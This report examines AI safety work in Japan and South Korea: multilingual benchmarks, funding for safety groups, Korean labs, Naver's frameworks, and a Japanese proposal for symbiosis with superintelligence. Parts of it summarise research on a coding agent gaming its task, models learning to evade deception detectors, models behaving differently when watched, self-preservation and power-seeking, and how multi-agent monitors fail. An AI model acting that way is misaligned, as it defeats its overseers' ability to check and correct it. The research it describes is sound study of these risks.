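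The opposing case is that many local benchmarks mainly test knowledge. A model that repeats a myth about Korean history may only lack training data on the subject, which its developer can fix by adding more Korean data. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model hides its goals or resists correction, so a model with a perfect score could still deceive its developer.

What counts as a good result on a bias test also depends on the developer's aim. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) compares how much more emotional models and local people rate women than men. The difference was 0.41 standard deviations for Koreans and 0.16 for HyperCLOVA X answering in Korean. That smaller gap would be progress for a developer who wants less stereotyping, but a failure for one who wants the model to reflect Korean opinion. The two aims can also conflict in training. *Bias Mitigation or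 Cultural Commonsense?* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) introduces a Japanese benchmark to test whether methods that reduce bias also damage a model's knowledge of social norms.

A failure is evidence about alignment if the harmful intent stays the same and only the language changes, but it may only show that the model needs local adaptation if the test item depends on a local event, law or stereotype. ROK-FORTRESS can distinguish these cases because its tasks come in matched versions, whereas a single score from a purely local benchmark cannot. Users need both kinds of test, since leaking a Korean's registration number does the same harm whether the cause is poor alignment or a lack of local knowledge.

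### Evidence that the gap has closed

The joint exercises are too old to show how current models behave. Both models in the ten-language test date from 2024, though *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, still cited it in July 2026. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's safety tests, reports minimal differences between seven languages for Claude Mythos Preview. The languages included Korean but not Japanese, and the result covers single requests, not long conversations or agents. Together with ROK-FORTRESS, it suggests that the gap for direct requests in Korean has largely disappeared in the best closed models.

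More convincing evidence would come from matched prompts in all three languages, with attacks that native speakers wrote from scratch. Graders who did not know which model had answered would have to find that rates of harmful answers and of refusing harmless requests were both similar across languages. The result would also have to hold for open models, and for agents whose tools work equally well in each language.

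If about 5 percent of answers are harmful in each language, the test would need roughly 900 separate prompts per language to measure the difference to within two percentage points. ROK-FORTRESS is already big enough for Korean. J-AISI's benchmark project, JAI-Trust, could supply a Japanese equivalent.

Developers could do much of this themselves. According to *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026), voluntary commitments launched in New Delhi in February 2026 call on model providers to run multilingual evaluations. If providers published separate scores for Korean and Japanese, along with where the prompts came from and how closely the graders agreed, users would not have to rely on results from two-year-old models.

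## Who works on alignment outside government, and who pays for it?

In Japan, most people who work on alignment outside government are volunteers with other jobs, and their organisations have almost no money. In South Korea, university laboratories and large companies do most of the work. They pay their researchers but mostly have them study nearer-term problems such as jailbreaks. Foreign organisations ran or paid for some of the main alignment meetings in both countries.

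### A reading group and a conference

Blaine William Rogers, a machine learning engineer, founded AI Safety Tokyo in January 2023. A year later, the group's funding proposal described Rogers as the only person in Japan inclined to work on AI safety, as far as Rogers knew after "some light research". Japanese academics had been holding meetings on AI and society since 2015, according to *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (Takahashi, 2024). Takahashi, of the research institute RIKEN, wrote about the long-term future of machine intelligence in 2018. The English-speaking newcomers and the Japanese academics evidently did not know each other yet.

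The reading group met 47 times in its first year, with an average attendance of seven. In all, 52 people came, including staff from Google, Amazon, Rakuten and the University of Tokyo. Rogers paid the costs personally because visa problems prevented him or her from seeking funding. Rogers later offered investors 1 percent of an "impact certificate", a share in whatever a charitable funder might pay for the first year's results. At the minimum valuation of $60,000, that share would have raised about $600.

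On 11 and 12 March 2023, the British alignment company Conjecture and Araya, a Tokyo AI and neuroscience company, held the Japan AI Alignment Conference. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund outside Japan, paid for the event and some travel. The organisers had planned for 30 to 40 people. Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* reports 65 attendees, of whom 27 came from Japan, 21 from the West and 17 attended online.

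In a survey after the conference, 91 percent of respondents said they would recommend it, and nearly all the Japanese respondents said they knew more about alignment than before. People who already knew the subject gained much less, and Conjecture thought the event had probably not advanced their research at all. Everyone spoke English, but some were uncomfortable with it. The introductory talk was too fast and too technical, and some participants left without knowing where to apply for money.

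The conference led participants to set up a Slack channel, which soon had nearly 150 members, and led Araya to hire at least one researcher to work on alignment full-time. Conjecture could not tell whether the conversation would fade or become a source of new research. Three years later, the conversation had grown a good deal, but its funding had not.

### What each group produces

The AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) came out of the 2023 conference. Takahashi chairs it, and Araya's chief executive, Ryota Kanai, is a cofounder. It was active by the first half of 2024 and celebrated its formal establishment at a symposium around September that year. In its proposal, AI Safety Tokyo called ALIGN a "funding organization", but by 2026 ALIGN needed funding itself.

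In 2024 it aimed to make alignment a normal part of public discussion, research and policy in Japan within 18 months. It ran webinars and study groups, and held a contest with the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence for scenarios about superintelligence. It also scheduled an introductory alignment course in Japanese for July. Takahashi called the course the first of its kind, although Masayuki Nagai of Effective Altruism Japan was already hosting an online study group in Japanese.

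ALIGN's researchers also do technical work. Yusuke Hayashi's project aims to detect when a model learns a pattern in its data during training. At each training step, the researchers calculate a "learning coefficient", a measure from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, that reflects how complex the model's solution is. A sudden change suggests that the model has learned a new structure, so researchers know where to look inside it. In another project, researchers use mathematics to study whether a society of humans, ordinary AI and superintelligent AI could be stable. This is part of ALIGN's wider work on symbiosis, which got its own division, the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, on 1 January 2026. The chapter asks the public for donations.

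Esa Koskinen, AI Safety Tokyo's volunteer director, counted the groups in 2026. The table follows Koskinen, in *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*.

| Group | People | Money | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiba AI Lab | About 35 researchers | Almost none | Technical research, some of it presented at the conferences ICML and ICLR |
| Independent researchers | About 25 | Almost none | Technical and governance research |
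| AI Safety Tokyo | 6 board members | Almost none | Monthly seminars, governance work, conferences |
| ALIGN | 6 board members | Almost none | Monthly panel talks, outreach to researchers |
| AGI Hub | 4 board members | $1,250 a month for one employee | Public discussion of existential risk |
| TARA Tokyo | 3 part-time teaching assistants | About half a full-time post | Teaching ARENA, a technical course in AI safety |
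| Other groups | About 25 part-time volunteers | Almost none | Translation, hackathons, student chapters, events |

The rows add up to about 100 people, but some rows overlap, since at least one researcher who works with Shiba AI Lab also teaches the ARENA course in Tokyo. The table also leaves out salaried researchers who study safety without belonging to this community. Japanese researchers built benchmarks such as AnswerCarefully and JUBAKU, and Tohoku University's Society and AI Research Division lists alignment and safety among its research themes. Koskinen's figures therefore describe the groups most worried about catastrophe better than they describe Japanese safety research as a whole.

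### From Tokyo to Oxford

AI Safety Tokyo's largest projects were the 2024 and 2025 editions of Japan's main AI safety conference, the Technical AI Safety Conference (TAIS). They brought people from J-AISI, RIKEN and Japanese universities together with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Oxford and Berkeley. AI Safety Tokyo organised both with Noeon Research, a Tokyo company that is trying to build general AI with a design people can inspect. The two organisations were close, and AI Safety Tokyo has listed Noeon's chief executive and Rogers, then a Noeon employee, among its members and guests.

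After the second conference, AI Safety Tokyo advertised for sponsors and collaborators for a third, which took place in Oxford on 14 May 2026. The conference's own *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026* lists Noeon and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as partners and MATS, an American training programme for alignment researchers, as sponsor, but does not list AI Safety Tokyo as either.

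Koskinen takes the conference's move to Oxford as a compliment to its quality, but also as a warning, because Tokyo had no funded organisation to keep it. The loss probably matters most to people early in their careers, who could meet foreign researchers in Tokyo without paying for a flight. Few had reached the main foreign programmes by other routes. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, told ALIGN in 2024 that MATS had no scholars from Japan at the time, and recommended courses in Japanese and a shared office. ALIGN's Ryuichi Maruyama replied that few people in Japan were highly interested in alignment to begin with.

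### The $2.1 million estimate

Koskinen spent about 120 hours examining the groups' finances and grant applications, then estimated what each could usefully spend in 2027. The total was about $2.1 million more than they expected to have. Koskinen thinks that money would let them hire about 35 researchers and 10 other staff, growing from 2.5 full-time posts to 44. The smallest sum that would relieve the worst bottlenecks is $426,000.

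Koskinen acknowledges that AI Safety Tokyo is one of the groups that would benefit. The spreadsheet is public and several people in the community helped correct it, which makes errors easier to find, but most of them probably also want the groups to get funding.

At Koskinen's figure of $60,000 a year for a mid-career researcher ($40,000 in salary plus 50 percent for taxes and other overheads), 41.5 extra posts would cost $2.49 million. Staying within $2.1 million would require an average of about $50,600 per post, which is possible if some staff are junior or start partway through the year.

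The comparison with the United States also needs a small correction. Koskinen takes American salaries of $80,000 to $110,000 and adds 30 percent for overheads:

- Low end: $80,000 × 1.3 = $104,000, which is 1.7 times the Japanese cost.
- High end: $110,000 × 1.3 = $143,000, which is 2.4 times the Japanese cost.

Koskinen gives a ratio of 1.8 to 2.3 because of rounding in intermediate steps. A larger uncertainty is whether the salaries are comparable. The American salaries are for entry-level research jobs and the Japanese one is for a mid-career researcher, so comparing equally experienced people might show a wider gap. But the Japanese figure is an average for researchers, and experienced AI specialists can ask for more. The ratio also depends on a weak yen. Koskinen's figures imply an exchange rate of about 160 yen to the dollar. At 120, the same Japanese researcher would cost about $81,000,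 and Americans would cost 1.3 to 1.8 times as much.

Low-cost researchers are a good investment only if they can do the work, and Koskinen has some evidence on this. About a dozen of Koskinen's contacts came to Japan from abroad, did independent safety research for around six months, failed to find funding and left the field. Some had already completed competitive training programmes. Koskinen had spoken to roughly a third of the community and guesses that the real number of such researchers is two to four times higher.

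### Why the grants don't come

In 2026, people close to Koskinen submitted 20 to 25 grant applications, and only very small ones for venue fees succeeded. This is weak evidence that funders overlook Japan in particular. If each application had a one in ten chance of success, a batch of that size would fail completely 7 to 12 percent of the time. Koskinen also reports that some applicants had not worked out their plans clearly enough.

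Other obstacles are more specific to Japan. Some researchers don't know that foreign funders exist, and others can't accept foreign grants for visa, tax or banking reasons. A Western grant can take 50 to 200 hours of work to obtain and usually covers only six to twelve months, which is unattractive to someone with a secure job at a Japanese company.

Koskinen proposes a Japanese nonprofit that would raise money abroad and pass it on. If 20 people each apply to five funders, they write 100 applications. If they each apply to the nonprofit instead, and it applies to the five funders, the total is 25. The nonprofit could also accept money on behalf of people whose visas prevent them from accepting it themselves. It would not help if funders think other projects are better. A researcher it rejects might also have nowhere else in Japan to apply.

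The state has money for AI safety, but these groups can get little of it. J-AISI has no grant programme. Other public money goes through commissioned projects at NEDO, a state agency for industrial research, and through GENIAC, a programme that subsidises computing for AI developers. Both suit companies and consortia better than a six-person nonprofit.

*AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*, a reply by a research engineer in Tokyo, disputes the diagnosis. The engineer does research with Shiba AI Lab and works for a startup that J-AISI and the Cabinet Office have hired to build a test environment for frontier models. The engineer argues that Japan first needs a "field strategy", a speciality that suits the country and gives researchers a reason to move there. Singapore, for example, chose AI testing and verification. In the Philippines, a volunteer-led safety community focused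 on governance, and one of its groups advised a working group of the House of Representatives in July 2026.

The engineer does not show that having a strategy brought in the money elsewhere. In the post, the engineer counts the American nonprofit FAR.AI's decision to open an office in Singapore as a success for that country's approach, but concedes that the two may be unconnected. Someone also has to write a strategy and persuade officials to follow it. Koskinen says that people in the community would lobby J-AISI and the Cabinet Office if paid, but that nobody wants to do it as a volunteer.

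About a year before Koskinen's post, AI Safety Tokyo took a position between the two, saying that it was shorter on people with time than on money, but that money could buy people's time. Many of its regular members were mid-career professionals who wanted to work on safety but couldn't find such jobs in Japan. Funding salaries would create some of those jobs immediately, while a strategy might help create them eventually.

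### University laboratories in South Korea

There is no clear public record of a South Korean nonprofit comparable to ALIGN or a long-running volunteer group like AI Safety Tokyo, though small groups may meet without publishing anything. In spring 2024, a doctoral student at KAIST, the country's leading science and technology university, organised a series of talks on AI safety and robustness. All five speakers worked or studied at foreign institutions, and most joined online.

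Korean universities do have researchers who work on safety as part of their ordinary jobs. Much of this work concerns whether a model's safety training survives an attack or a change to the model:

- At KAIST, Kee-Eung Kim's laboratory published a method in 2025 for teaching models to put safety first when they receive conflicting instructions. The KAIST AIPR Lab presents it as a response to jailbreaks.
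- Another KAIST team, under Changick Kim, works on a problem that arises when customers train a model further on their own data, which can erase its refusals. KAIST's *Professor Changick Kim's Team Develops Key Technology to Make Personalized AI Safer* reports that their method preserves safety without extra safety data at that stage.
- At Sogang University, Hwaran Lee builds safety datasets and studies red teaming and safety training, according to a CV from Lee (2025).

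Some of the work is closer to the concerns of English-language alignment research. Seongyun Lee, a doctoral student at KAIST, studies misalignment in AI agents. Sungjin Ahn's group at KAIST has a joint programme with Mila, the Canadian institute associated with Yoshua Bengio, and Bengio co-advises one of its postdoctoral researchers. The group's website has a section on "Scientist AI", Bengio's proposal for a system that explains the world without having goals of its own. Seoul National University's most visible contribution is on policy, through its AI Policy Initiative and Park, the law professor who advised the science ministry on the AI Basic Act.

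Unlike most of the Tokyo volunteers, these researchers have a post or a place on a degree course. In return, they have to publish papers that machine learning conferences will accept, and it is easier to publish a better defence against jailbreaks than an argument about whether humans could control a superintelligence. This may partly explain why South Korea has produced more safety engineering than debate about extinction, although nobody has surveyed Korean researchers about it.

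### The Seoul Alignment Workshop

FAR.AI held its Alignment Workshop in Seoul on 6 July 2026, after earlier workshops in cities including London, Singapore and Vienna. Many researchers were already in Seoul for ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Nearly 200 people attended from AI companies, universities, governments and safety organisations, according to FAR.AI's summary, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026).

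Many speakers argued that researchers cannot yet measure safety reliably. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT had asked a coding agent to improve a prompt for a planning puzzle, and the agent wrote the solution into the prompt. Like the boat-racing program, it scored well without doing what the task was meant to achieve.

Two talks dealt with models that conceal what they are doing. Chris Cundy of FAR.AI trained models with a penalty whenever a detector found signs of deception in their internal activity. With a stronger penalty, the models mostly learned to evade the detector, though at some settings they became honest. Lu Wang of the University of Michigan found that models obeyed their developer more often when told they might be watched, and the difference grew as the stated chance of being watched rose.

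Noam Brown of OpenAI warned about cheap tests. GPT-5.5 scored 82 percent on a cybersecurity test and its predecessor 79, but the older model had spent much longer thinking, and the gap was large once Brown took that into account. A model that looks harmless in a brief test may therefore be dangerous when someone pays for more computing power. This is a concern for K-AISI, which is short of equipment.

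K-AISI's director, Kim Myuhng-ju, criticised compute thresholds, such as the one in South Korea's law, at a panel on governance. Kim argued that a small specialised model can do serious harm, and that tools or autonomy can make an ordinary model riskier without changing its size. Kim would decide which models need a mandatory safety evaluation by considering compute along with demonstrated abilities, autonomy, number of users, access to tools and the sensitivity of the field. This would catch more of the dangerous models, but several of these factors change after release, so a regulator would have to keep checking.

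Very little of the work presented was Korean. FAR.AI's summary names 26 people, and Kim is the only one with a Korean affiliation. Three were from Chinese institutions (Alibaba, Fudan University and Tsinghua University) and none from Japanese ones. Koreans may have made up a much larger share of the audience, and because the event was off the record by default, there is no public record of conversations outside the talks. Still, Seoul mainly hosted a foreign programme, much as Tokyo had in 2023, although the Tokyo organisers did set aside a morning for participants' own talks.

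### Naver's two safety frameworks

Naver, which runs South Korea's main search engine and develops the HyperCLOVA X models, published its first AI safety framework on 17 June 2024, less than a month after it and other companies promised at the Seoul summit to write one. NAVER's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) names two risks: loss of control, which it defines as AI "causing severe disempowerment of the human species", and misuse, such as the development of biochemical weapons. Naver has since edited the online copy, but its June 2024 press release describes the same two risks.

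To address loss of control, Naver said it would evaluate its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold, using training compute as a guide to performance. The sixfold rule was useful only as protection against a sudden jump. In 2024 Kidd cited an estimate that the compute used for frontier language models was growing fivefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes about 13 months (ln 6 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 1.1 years), by which time Naver would already have done four quarterly reviews. The framework also didn't specify what result would count as alarming or what Naver would do about it.

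For misuse, the framework was more definite. Naver would ask whether a system had a general or a special purpose, and how much it needed safeguards:

| | Little need for safeguards | Great need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Release and monitor | Withhold until further measures are in place |
| Special purpose | Release only to authorised users | Do not release |

A general chatbot that could explain how to make a nerve agent would belong in the top right cell, so Naver would hold it back until it had blocked that ability. The board, or its risk management committee, would make the final decision.

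Naver replaced this approach on 7 July 2026, the day after the workshop. Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework*, reports that the company presented the new version at the Seoul Forum on AI Safety. NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) shifts the focus from models to services, such as a shopping agent. Naver explains that one service may now combine several models, some from other companies, and that the same model can be harmless in one service and risky in another.

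The new framework has four steps. Naver first identifies who might be harmed (users, other members of society or the businesses around the service) and what they might lose (life and physical safety, economic value or fair treatment), which gives nine kinds of risk. If a shopping agent buys the wrong television, for example, the user suffers an economic loss. Naver then asks whether the service is in a field that the AI Basic Act treats as high-impact, how widely people will use it and how serious the effects could be. The answers determine the safeguards. A high-impact service with serious potential effects needs an assessment before launch and regular evaluation afterwards, while Naver can deal with most problems in a narrow, low-risk service after launch. Finally, the team that runs the service applies the safeguards with guidance from an AI Safety Center that Naver set up in March 2026,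 and the board still makes the final decision.

This is a better fit for what Naver's customers use, and the new centre is responsible for carrying it out. But the text no longer includes loss of control, the three-month reviews, the sixfold trigger or the instruction not to release the most dangerous systems. Naver says it based the new categories on the *misuse* risks in the old framework, but does not explain what happened to the other half of that framework. It does promise to examine new risks from agents that act for users. An agent that deceived its testers could fit one of the nine categories if someone had already identified the harm it might do, but the new framework includes no instruction to look for the deception.

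The change brings Naver closer to South Korean law, which also has more detailed rules for high-impact uses than for the most capable models. A company that relies partly on other firms' models may reasonably leave tests for loss of control to those firms, but that is a weaker reason to omit them for HyperCLOVA X, which Naver builds itself.

### Other Korean and Japanese developers

Kakao announced an AI Safety Initiative in October 2024, LG AI Research publishes regular reports on AI ethics, and Samsung Electronics signed the same commitments as Naver at the Seoul summit. A commitment or an ethics report is useful mainly if outsiders can find out what the company would do with a model that failed a test. Even Naver's first framework did not include this information for loss of control.

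There is no clear public record of a Japanese developer adopting a framework with triggers like those Naver adopted in 2024, but Japanese developers do pay for some safety research. On 18 February 2026, SB Intuitions, the SoftBank group's model developer, began a joint project with NICT, a state research institute for communications technology. NICT (2026) says the project aims to combine a high level of safety with strong performance in Japanese, using language data it has collected over many years. The project could improve how SB Intuitions' models behave, but the company would still need a rule for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.

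## What is the Japanese proposal for symbiosis with superintelligent AI?

Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo and a director of ALIGN, thinks people may eventually lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He wants researchers to prepare for that by studying how humans could survive and live well alongside such AI. Yamakawa and his colleagues have so far produced an argument, a manifesto and a design for AIs that police one another. They have run one public test, which covered a small part of the design, and there was no public record of the results by early December 2026.

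### From Post-Singularity Symbiosis to Intelligence Symbiosis

Yamakawa and Matsuo (2023) argued in *Life Revolution Scenario* that life, including the human race, would last longer if digital life forms replaced humans in the dominant position. *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (Yamakawa, 2024) called for a new research field, Post-Singularity Symbiosis, to study how people could adapt and survive after the singularity, the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence. *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto, 2024) added the well-being of AI to the field's aims.

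In June 2025 Yamakawa published *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025), a one-sentence statement for people to sign. It calls symbiosis among "diverse intelligences", including humans and AIs, the most promising route to a sustainable future. Early signatories included the science fiction writer Satoshi Hase and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who argues that nobody can control sufficiently advanced AI. ALIGN's Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, which Yamakawa chairs, took over the work in January 2026. Its council includes AI researchers, philosophers, neuroscientists and the blogger bioshok3.

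### The argument, premise by premise

Put together from several papers, the argument runs like this:

1. AI more capable than humans will probably arrive, because the technology is advancing quickly and halting it would be difficult.
2. People may be unable to keep control of it.
3. An AI that lasts will want to preserve itself, including the hardware it runs on.
4. Such an AI could come to care about others, and what people do now affects the odds.
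5. People should therefore also study how to live beside it while keeping as many of their present values as they can.

Yamakawa argues for the first premise only briefly. He concedes that superintelligence could take more than a century, that humanity might halt its development, or that someone might find a way to control it. The research would be unnecessary in any of those cases, so he presents it as insurance.

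The 2024 paper assumes the second premise with little argument. *Why We Need an AI Immune System Now*, by the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, has since given two arguments for it. One is that errors can spread between AI agents faster than people can respond. An error can reach 50 or more systems in tens of seconds, while people notice it after 10 minutes and can act only after 30 minutes. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, attacks and manipulation spread faster than its human operators could follow. This is a good argument for automatic safeguards, but it doesn't establish that people will lose control, since people still control the electricity supply even though circuit breakers act faster than any person.

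The other argument is that human judgment can no longer serve as the standard for AI. The chapter counts 15 cases between August 2024 and February 2026 in which models became too capable for a test to measure. It also notes that models memorise test questions and behave differently when they detect a test. Most of the examples it describes are tests of ability, such as school arithmetic and doctoral-level science, and a model's success on these doesn't make people less able to judge what counts as harm. Memorisation and test detection are more serious problems, but they make it hard to check whether a model meets *any* standard, including one that AIs developed themselves.

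Yamakawa acknowledges that the third premise is an assumption. It rests on "instrumental convergence", the hypothesis that AIs with very different goals would pursue the same means, such as staying switched on. He takes this hypothesis from English-language work by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom.

The fourth premise, which matters most, is an assumption. Yamakawa (2025), in *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"*, calls it the Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis, which holds that advanced AI may converge on benevolent values under certain conditions. He adopts it because human efforts would otherwise be futile. That is a reason to act as though the hypothesis were true, but not evidence for it. The reasoning also works only if control has already failed, because keeping control or halting development could protect people even if AI never became benevolent.

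### Influencing the AI and preparing people

Part of the research would try to influence what a superintelligence values. Yamakawa hopes for "universal altruism", a concern for all intelligent life, and suggests using simulations of many interacting AIs to find out what produces it. He also suggests a go-between AI that is modelled on the human brain and easy for people to interpret.

Yamakawa also makes some less friendly suggestions. People could develop ways to attack a superintelligence, or bluff about having kill switches, to make it build stronger defences. He warns that this might destroy trust. The bluff is also unlikely to fool an AI trained on the web, because the proposal is on a public website.

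Progress here would mean finding a way to train today's models to protect a weaker party even when they would gain by harming it and believe nobody is watching. The last condition matters because being watched can change how a model behaves, as Lu Wang found. Yamakawa's 2024 paper proposes this kind of research but has no results.

Yamakawa's proposal also covers how people would find a purpose in life without work, pass on culture, decentralise institutions so that no single AI dominates them, and settle in space. In *Proposing Human Survival Strategy based on the NAIA Vision*, he proposes an organisation to act as humanity's point of contact with advanced AIs, which the AIs would trust more than any other human body. Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* summarises a talk in which he described a transition from human-led to collaborative and finally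 AI-led governance.

These proposals are hard to assess because most have no measure of success. Decentralisation is an exception, since a city could check how long its hospitals and water supply would keep working if a major AI provider failed. There is no public record of the chapter running an exercise like that.

### Emergent machine ethics

Developers now set AI systems' standards from outside, through human ratings or written principles. Emergent machine ethics is the study of how moral norms could instead arise from interactions among AIs and between AIs and people. The chapter proposes that researchers work out mathematically when cooperative norms arise, build a system through which AIs and people evaluate each other's conduct, and try to make the resulting norms acceptable to humans.

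The chapter argues that such norms are likely to last because every AI has an interest in a stable society, whatever its other goals. It also argues that cooperation comes more easily to digital beings, since copying information takes them very little effort and sharing knowledge does not use it up. But chips and electricity are scarce, and AIs could compete for them much as animals compete for food.

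A standard example from game theory shows how a norm can hold without anyone imposing it. Suppose two AIs share a data centre. If both keep to their share, each gains 3 points a round. If one takes more, it gains 5 points once, after which the other stops cooperating and both get 1 point a round. Let δ be the probability of another round.

- Always sharing is worth 3 / (1 − δ).
- Grabbing is worth 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

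Sharing is at least as good as not sharing if δ is 1/2 or more, so two AIs that expect to keep meeting have a selfish reason to share.

If one of the AIs is replaced with a person who cannot retaliate, the other AI can take 5 points every round, which is worth 5 / (1 − δ). That is more than 3 / (1 − δ) for every value of δ, so expecting to meet again no longer gives the AI a reason to cooperate. A society of AIs could therefore have strong norms that protect AIs but not humans. The chapter states that it cannot guarantee people will find the norms acceptable, and describes its work as improving the odds.

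Researchers would make progress if they could state the conditions under which a norm protects those who cannot retaliate, and then see that norm emerge among agents not trained to follow it. So far, the field has produced only workshops and theory. Yamakawa, Slavkovik and Rzepka (2026) helped organise a workshop in Singapore in January 2026. They believed it was the first international workshop to combine emergent ethics with formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about how a system behaves.

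*Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, a workshop paper by Inoue, uses Aristotle's types of government to compare rule by one AI, competition among a few, and an "ecosystem" of AIs, people and companies that depend on each other. Inoue traces the ecosystem idea to a 2017 interview with Yamakawa and considers it the most promising of the three. It could still decay into "mob rule" if its members chased short-term gains, exhausted shared resources or passed errors along the network. Inoue's case for the ecosystem depends on AIs and people needing each other, but AIs may stop needing people.

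### The AI immune system

The AI immune system is the most concrete part of the programme. AIs would monitor each other and restrain any that became dangerous, much as the body fights unfamiliar infections. The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *AI Immune System (AIS)* describes four layers in the system.

Suppose an agent that assesses insurance claims agrees with another agent to inflate a payout by 20 percent and split the difference. "Edge sensors" would detect something unusual in the agents' logs. A "local guardian" would collect the warnings and could isolate the agents at once. It would pass harder cases to a "regional hub", where monitors would reach a joint decision in one to three seconds, even if an attacker had compromised some of them. A global layer would combine reports from across the system and update the rules. The whole response is meant to take 15 to 30 seconds.

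According to the chapter, deceiving many monitors at once becomes exponentially harder as their number grows. If each of ten monitors misses a deception 30 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about 1 in 170,000. But monitors built on the same model would probably miss many of the same deceptions. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance that all ten miss it would still be 30 percent.

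False alarms are another problem. If 1 in 10,000 conversations between agents is harmful, and the monitors catch all of these but also flag 1 percent of the innocent ones, they will raise about 100 false alarms for each real case. A system that acts within 30 seconds without asking anyone would interrupt a lot of legitimate business.

The chapter has tested only the outermost layer. Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *AI Immune System* (2026) announced a competition that ran from 1 April to 31 May 2026, with $3,000 in prizes. The host, Bitgrit (2026), gave entrants conversations between AI agents, which their software had to label harmful or harmless. In some of the harmful conversations, the agents hid their purpose in ordinary language, and in some of the harmless ones, they coordinated in ways that benefited everyone. Entrants could not use commercial models such as GPT or Claude, and their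 software had to run on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

The organisers planned to announce the winners on 30 June. Good scores would show that fairly cheap software can spot suspicious conversations in a fixed set of transcripts. They would be little evidence that the system could stop an agent in time, or cope with one that changed its tactics to avoid detection. The competition also relied on human standards of harm, which are unreliable according to the chapter. The chapter's plan is to start connecting the system to emergent standards in the phase that begins in 2027.

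A better test would run live agents in a closed environment, let attackers adapt to the monitors, and report missed attacks and false alarms.

### Empowerment and power-seeking

A more mathematical result from two ALIGN researchers gives some reason to worry about the fourth premise. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that an ideal agent could seek power out of something like curiosity, even when power brings no immediate reward.

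Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of action affects what happens next. In its simplest form, for actions *a* and outcomes *o*, it is

empowerment = max Σ p(a) p(o|a) log₂ [p(o|a) / p(o)]

where p(o|a) is the probability of an outcome after a given action, and the maximum is over how often the agent takes each action. The result is in bits. Consider a robot that can try to open or shut a door, so that there are two actions and two outcomes. The robot's empowerment is highest if it chooses each action half the time.

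- **The door works.** Each action always has its intended result, so empowerment is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit.
- **The door is stuck shut.** Both actions lead to the same outcome, so empowerment is log₂(1/1) = 0 bits.
- **A person sometimes takes over.** One time in five, a person sets the door by tossing a coin. The robot then gets its intended result 90 percent of the time, and its empowerment is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits.

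A robot maximizing its own empowerment would gain almost half a bit by keeping the person away from the door. It would have this incentive even if it didn't dislike the person or want the door open.

Hayashi and Takahashi apply this idea to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, weighs each by how well it fits the evidence, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. A related agent, Self-AIXI, learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible future.

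"Variational" empowerment is an approximation of empowerment that an agent could work with. For Self-AIXI, Hayashi and Takahashi write it as

variational empowerment = empowerment − gap

where the gap measures how far the agent's predictions of its own actions are from the best possible policy. They argue that the gap shrinks to zero as the agent learns, so its variational empowerment rises to a maximum.

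This result is narrower than the title suggests. If the gap starts at 0.4 bits, learning takes a robot at the working door from 0.6 bits to 1 and a robot at the stuck door from −0.4 to 0. Both have closed the gap, but the second robot still controls nothing, and the equation does not show that it would look for a better door. Hayashi and Takahashi argue for that step in words, because earning more reward often requires states in which the agent has more control.

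Earlier work had mostly explained power-seeking as a means to future reward. The paper suggests that curiosity could be a second cause. It is weaker evidence that real systems will seek power, because it has no experiments and makes strong assumptions, including unlimited computing power. If curiosity can lead to power-seeking, giving an AI a harmless goal may not be enough to prevent it. Hayashi and Takahashi warn that even an AI scientist interested only in the truth could seek control. They recommend alignment constraints and safe ways of exploring, both conventional remedies.

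### Objections and replies

Critics can object that an AI without good values has no reason to cooperate with people it has no use for. A reader of the manifesto similarly wrote on LessWrong that equal coexistence with superintelligence would first require solving alignment or control.

Yamakawa replies partly that humans could be useful to AIs. In the 2024 paper he mentions human labour, human culture as a source of ethics, and the records of human games that helped train the Go program AlphaGo. At the first dialogue, he said that AIs could learn from the robustness and redundancy of biological societies. But AIs could learn most of this once and then do without people, and Yamakawa suggests estimating when a superintelligence would no longer need humans.

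Another LessWrong reader defended the manifesto by arguing that coexistence need not be equal, and that the work is for cases in which a superintelligence is neither fully aligned nor fully misaligned. This defence is more convincing, because preparation could make a difference with an AI that cares about people a little. But the reader gives up the manifesto's aim of coexistence "on equal terms".

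Planning for lost control could also weaken efforts to keep it. Suppose people have a 60 percent chance of keeping control, which leads to a good outcome, and a 5 percent chance of a good outcome if they lose it. The overall chance of a good outcome is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 62 percent. If research on symbiosis doubles the 5 percent to 10, the total rises to 64 percent. That gain disappears if the research also lowers the chance of keeping control by a little over two percentage points, for instance by drawing skilled researchers away from work on control or by making loss of control seem normal.

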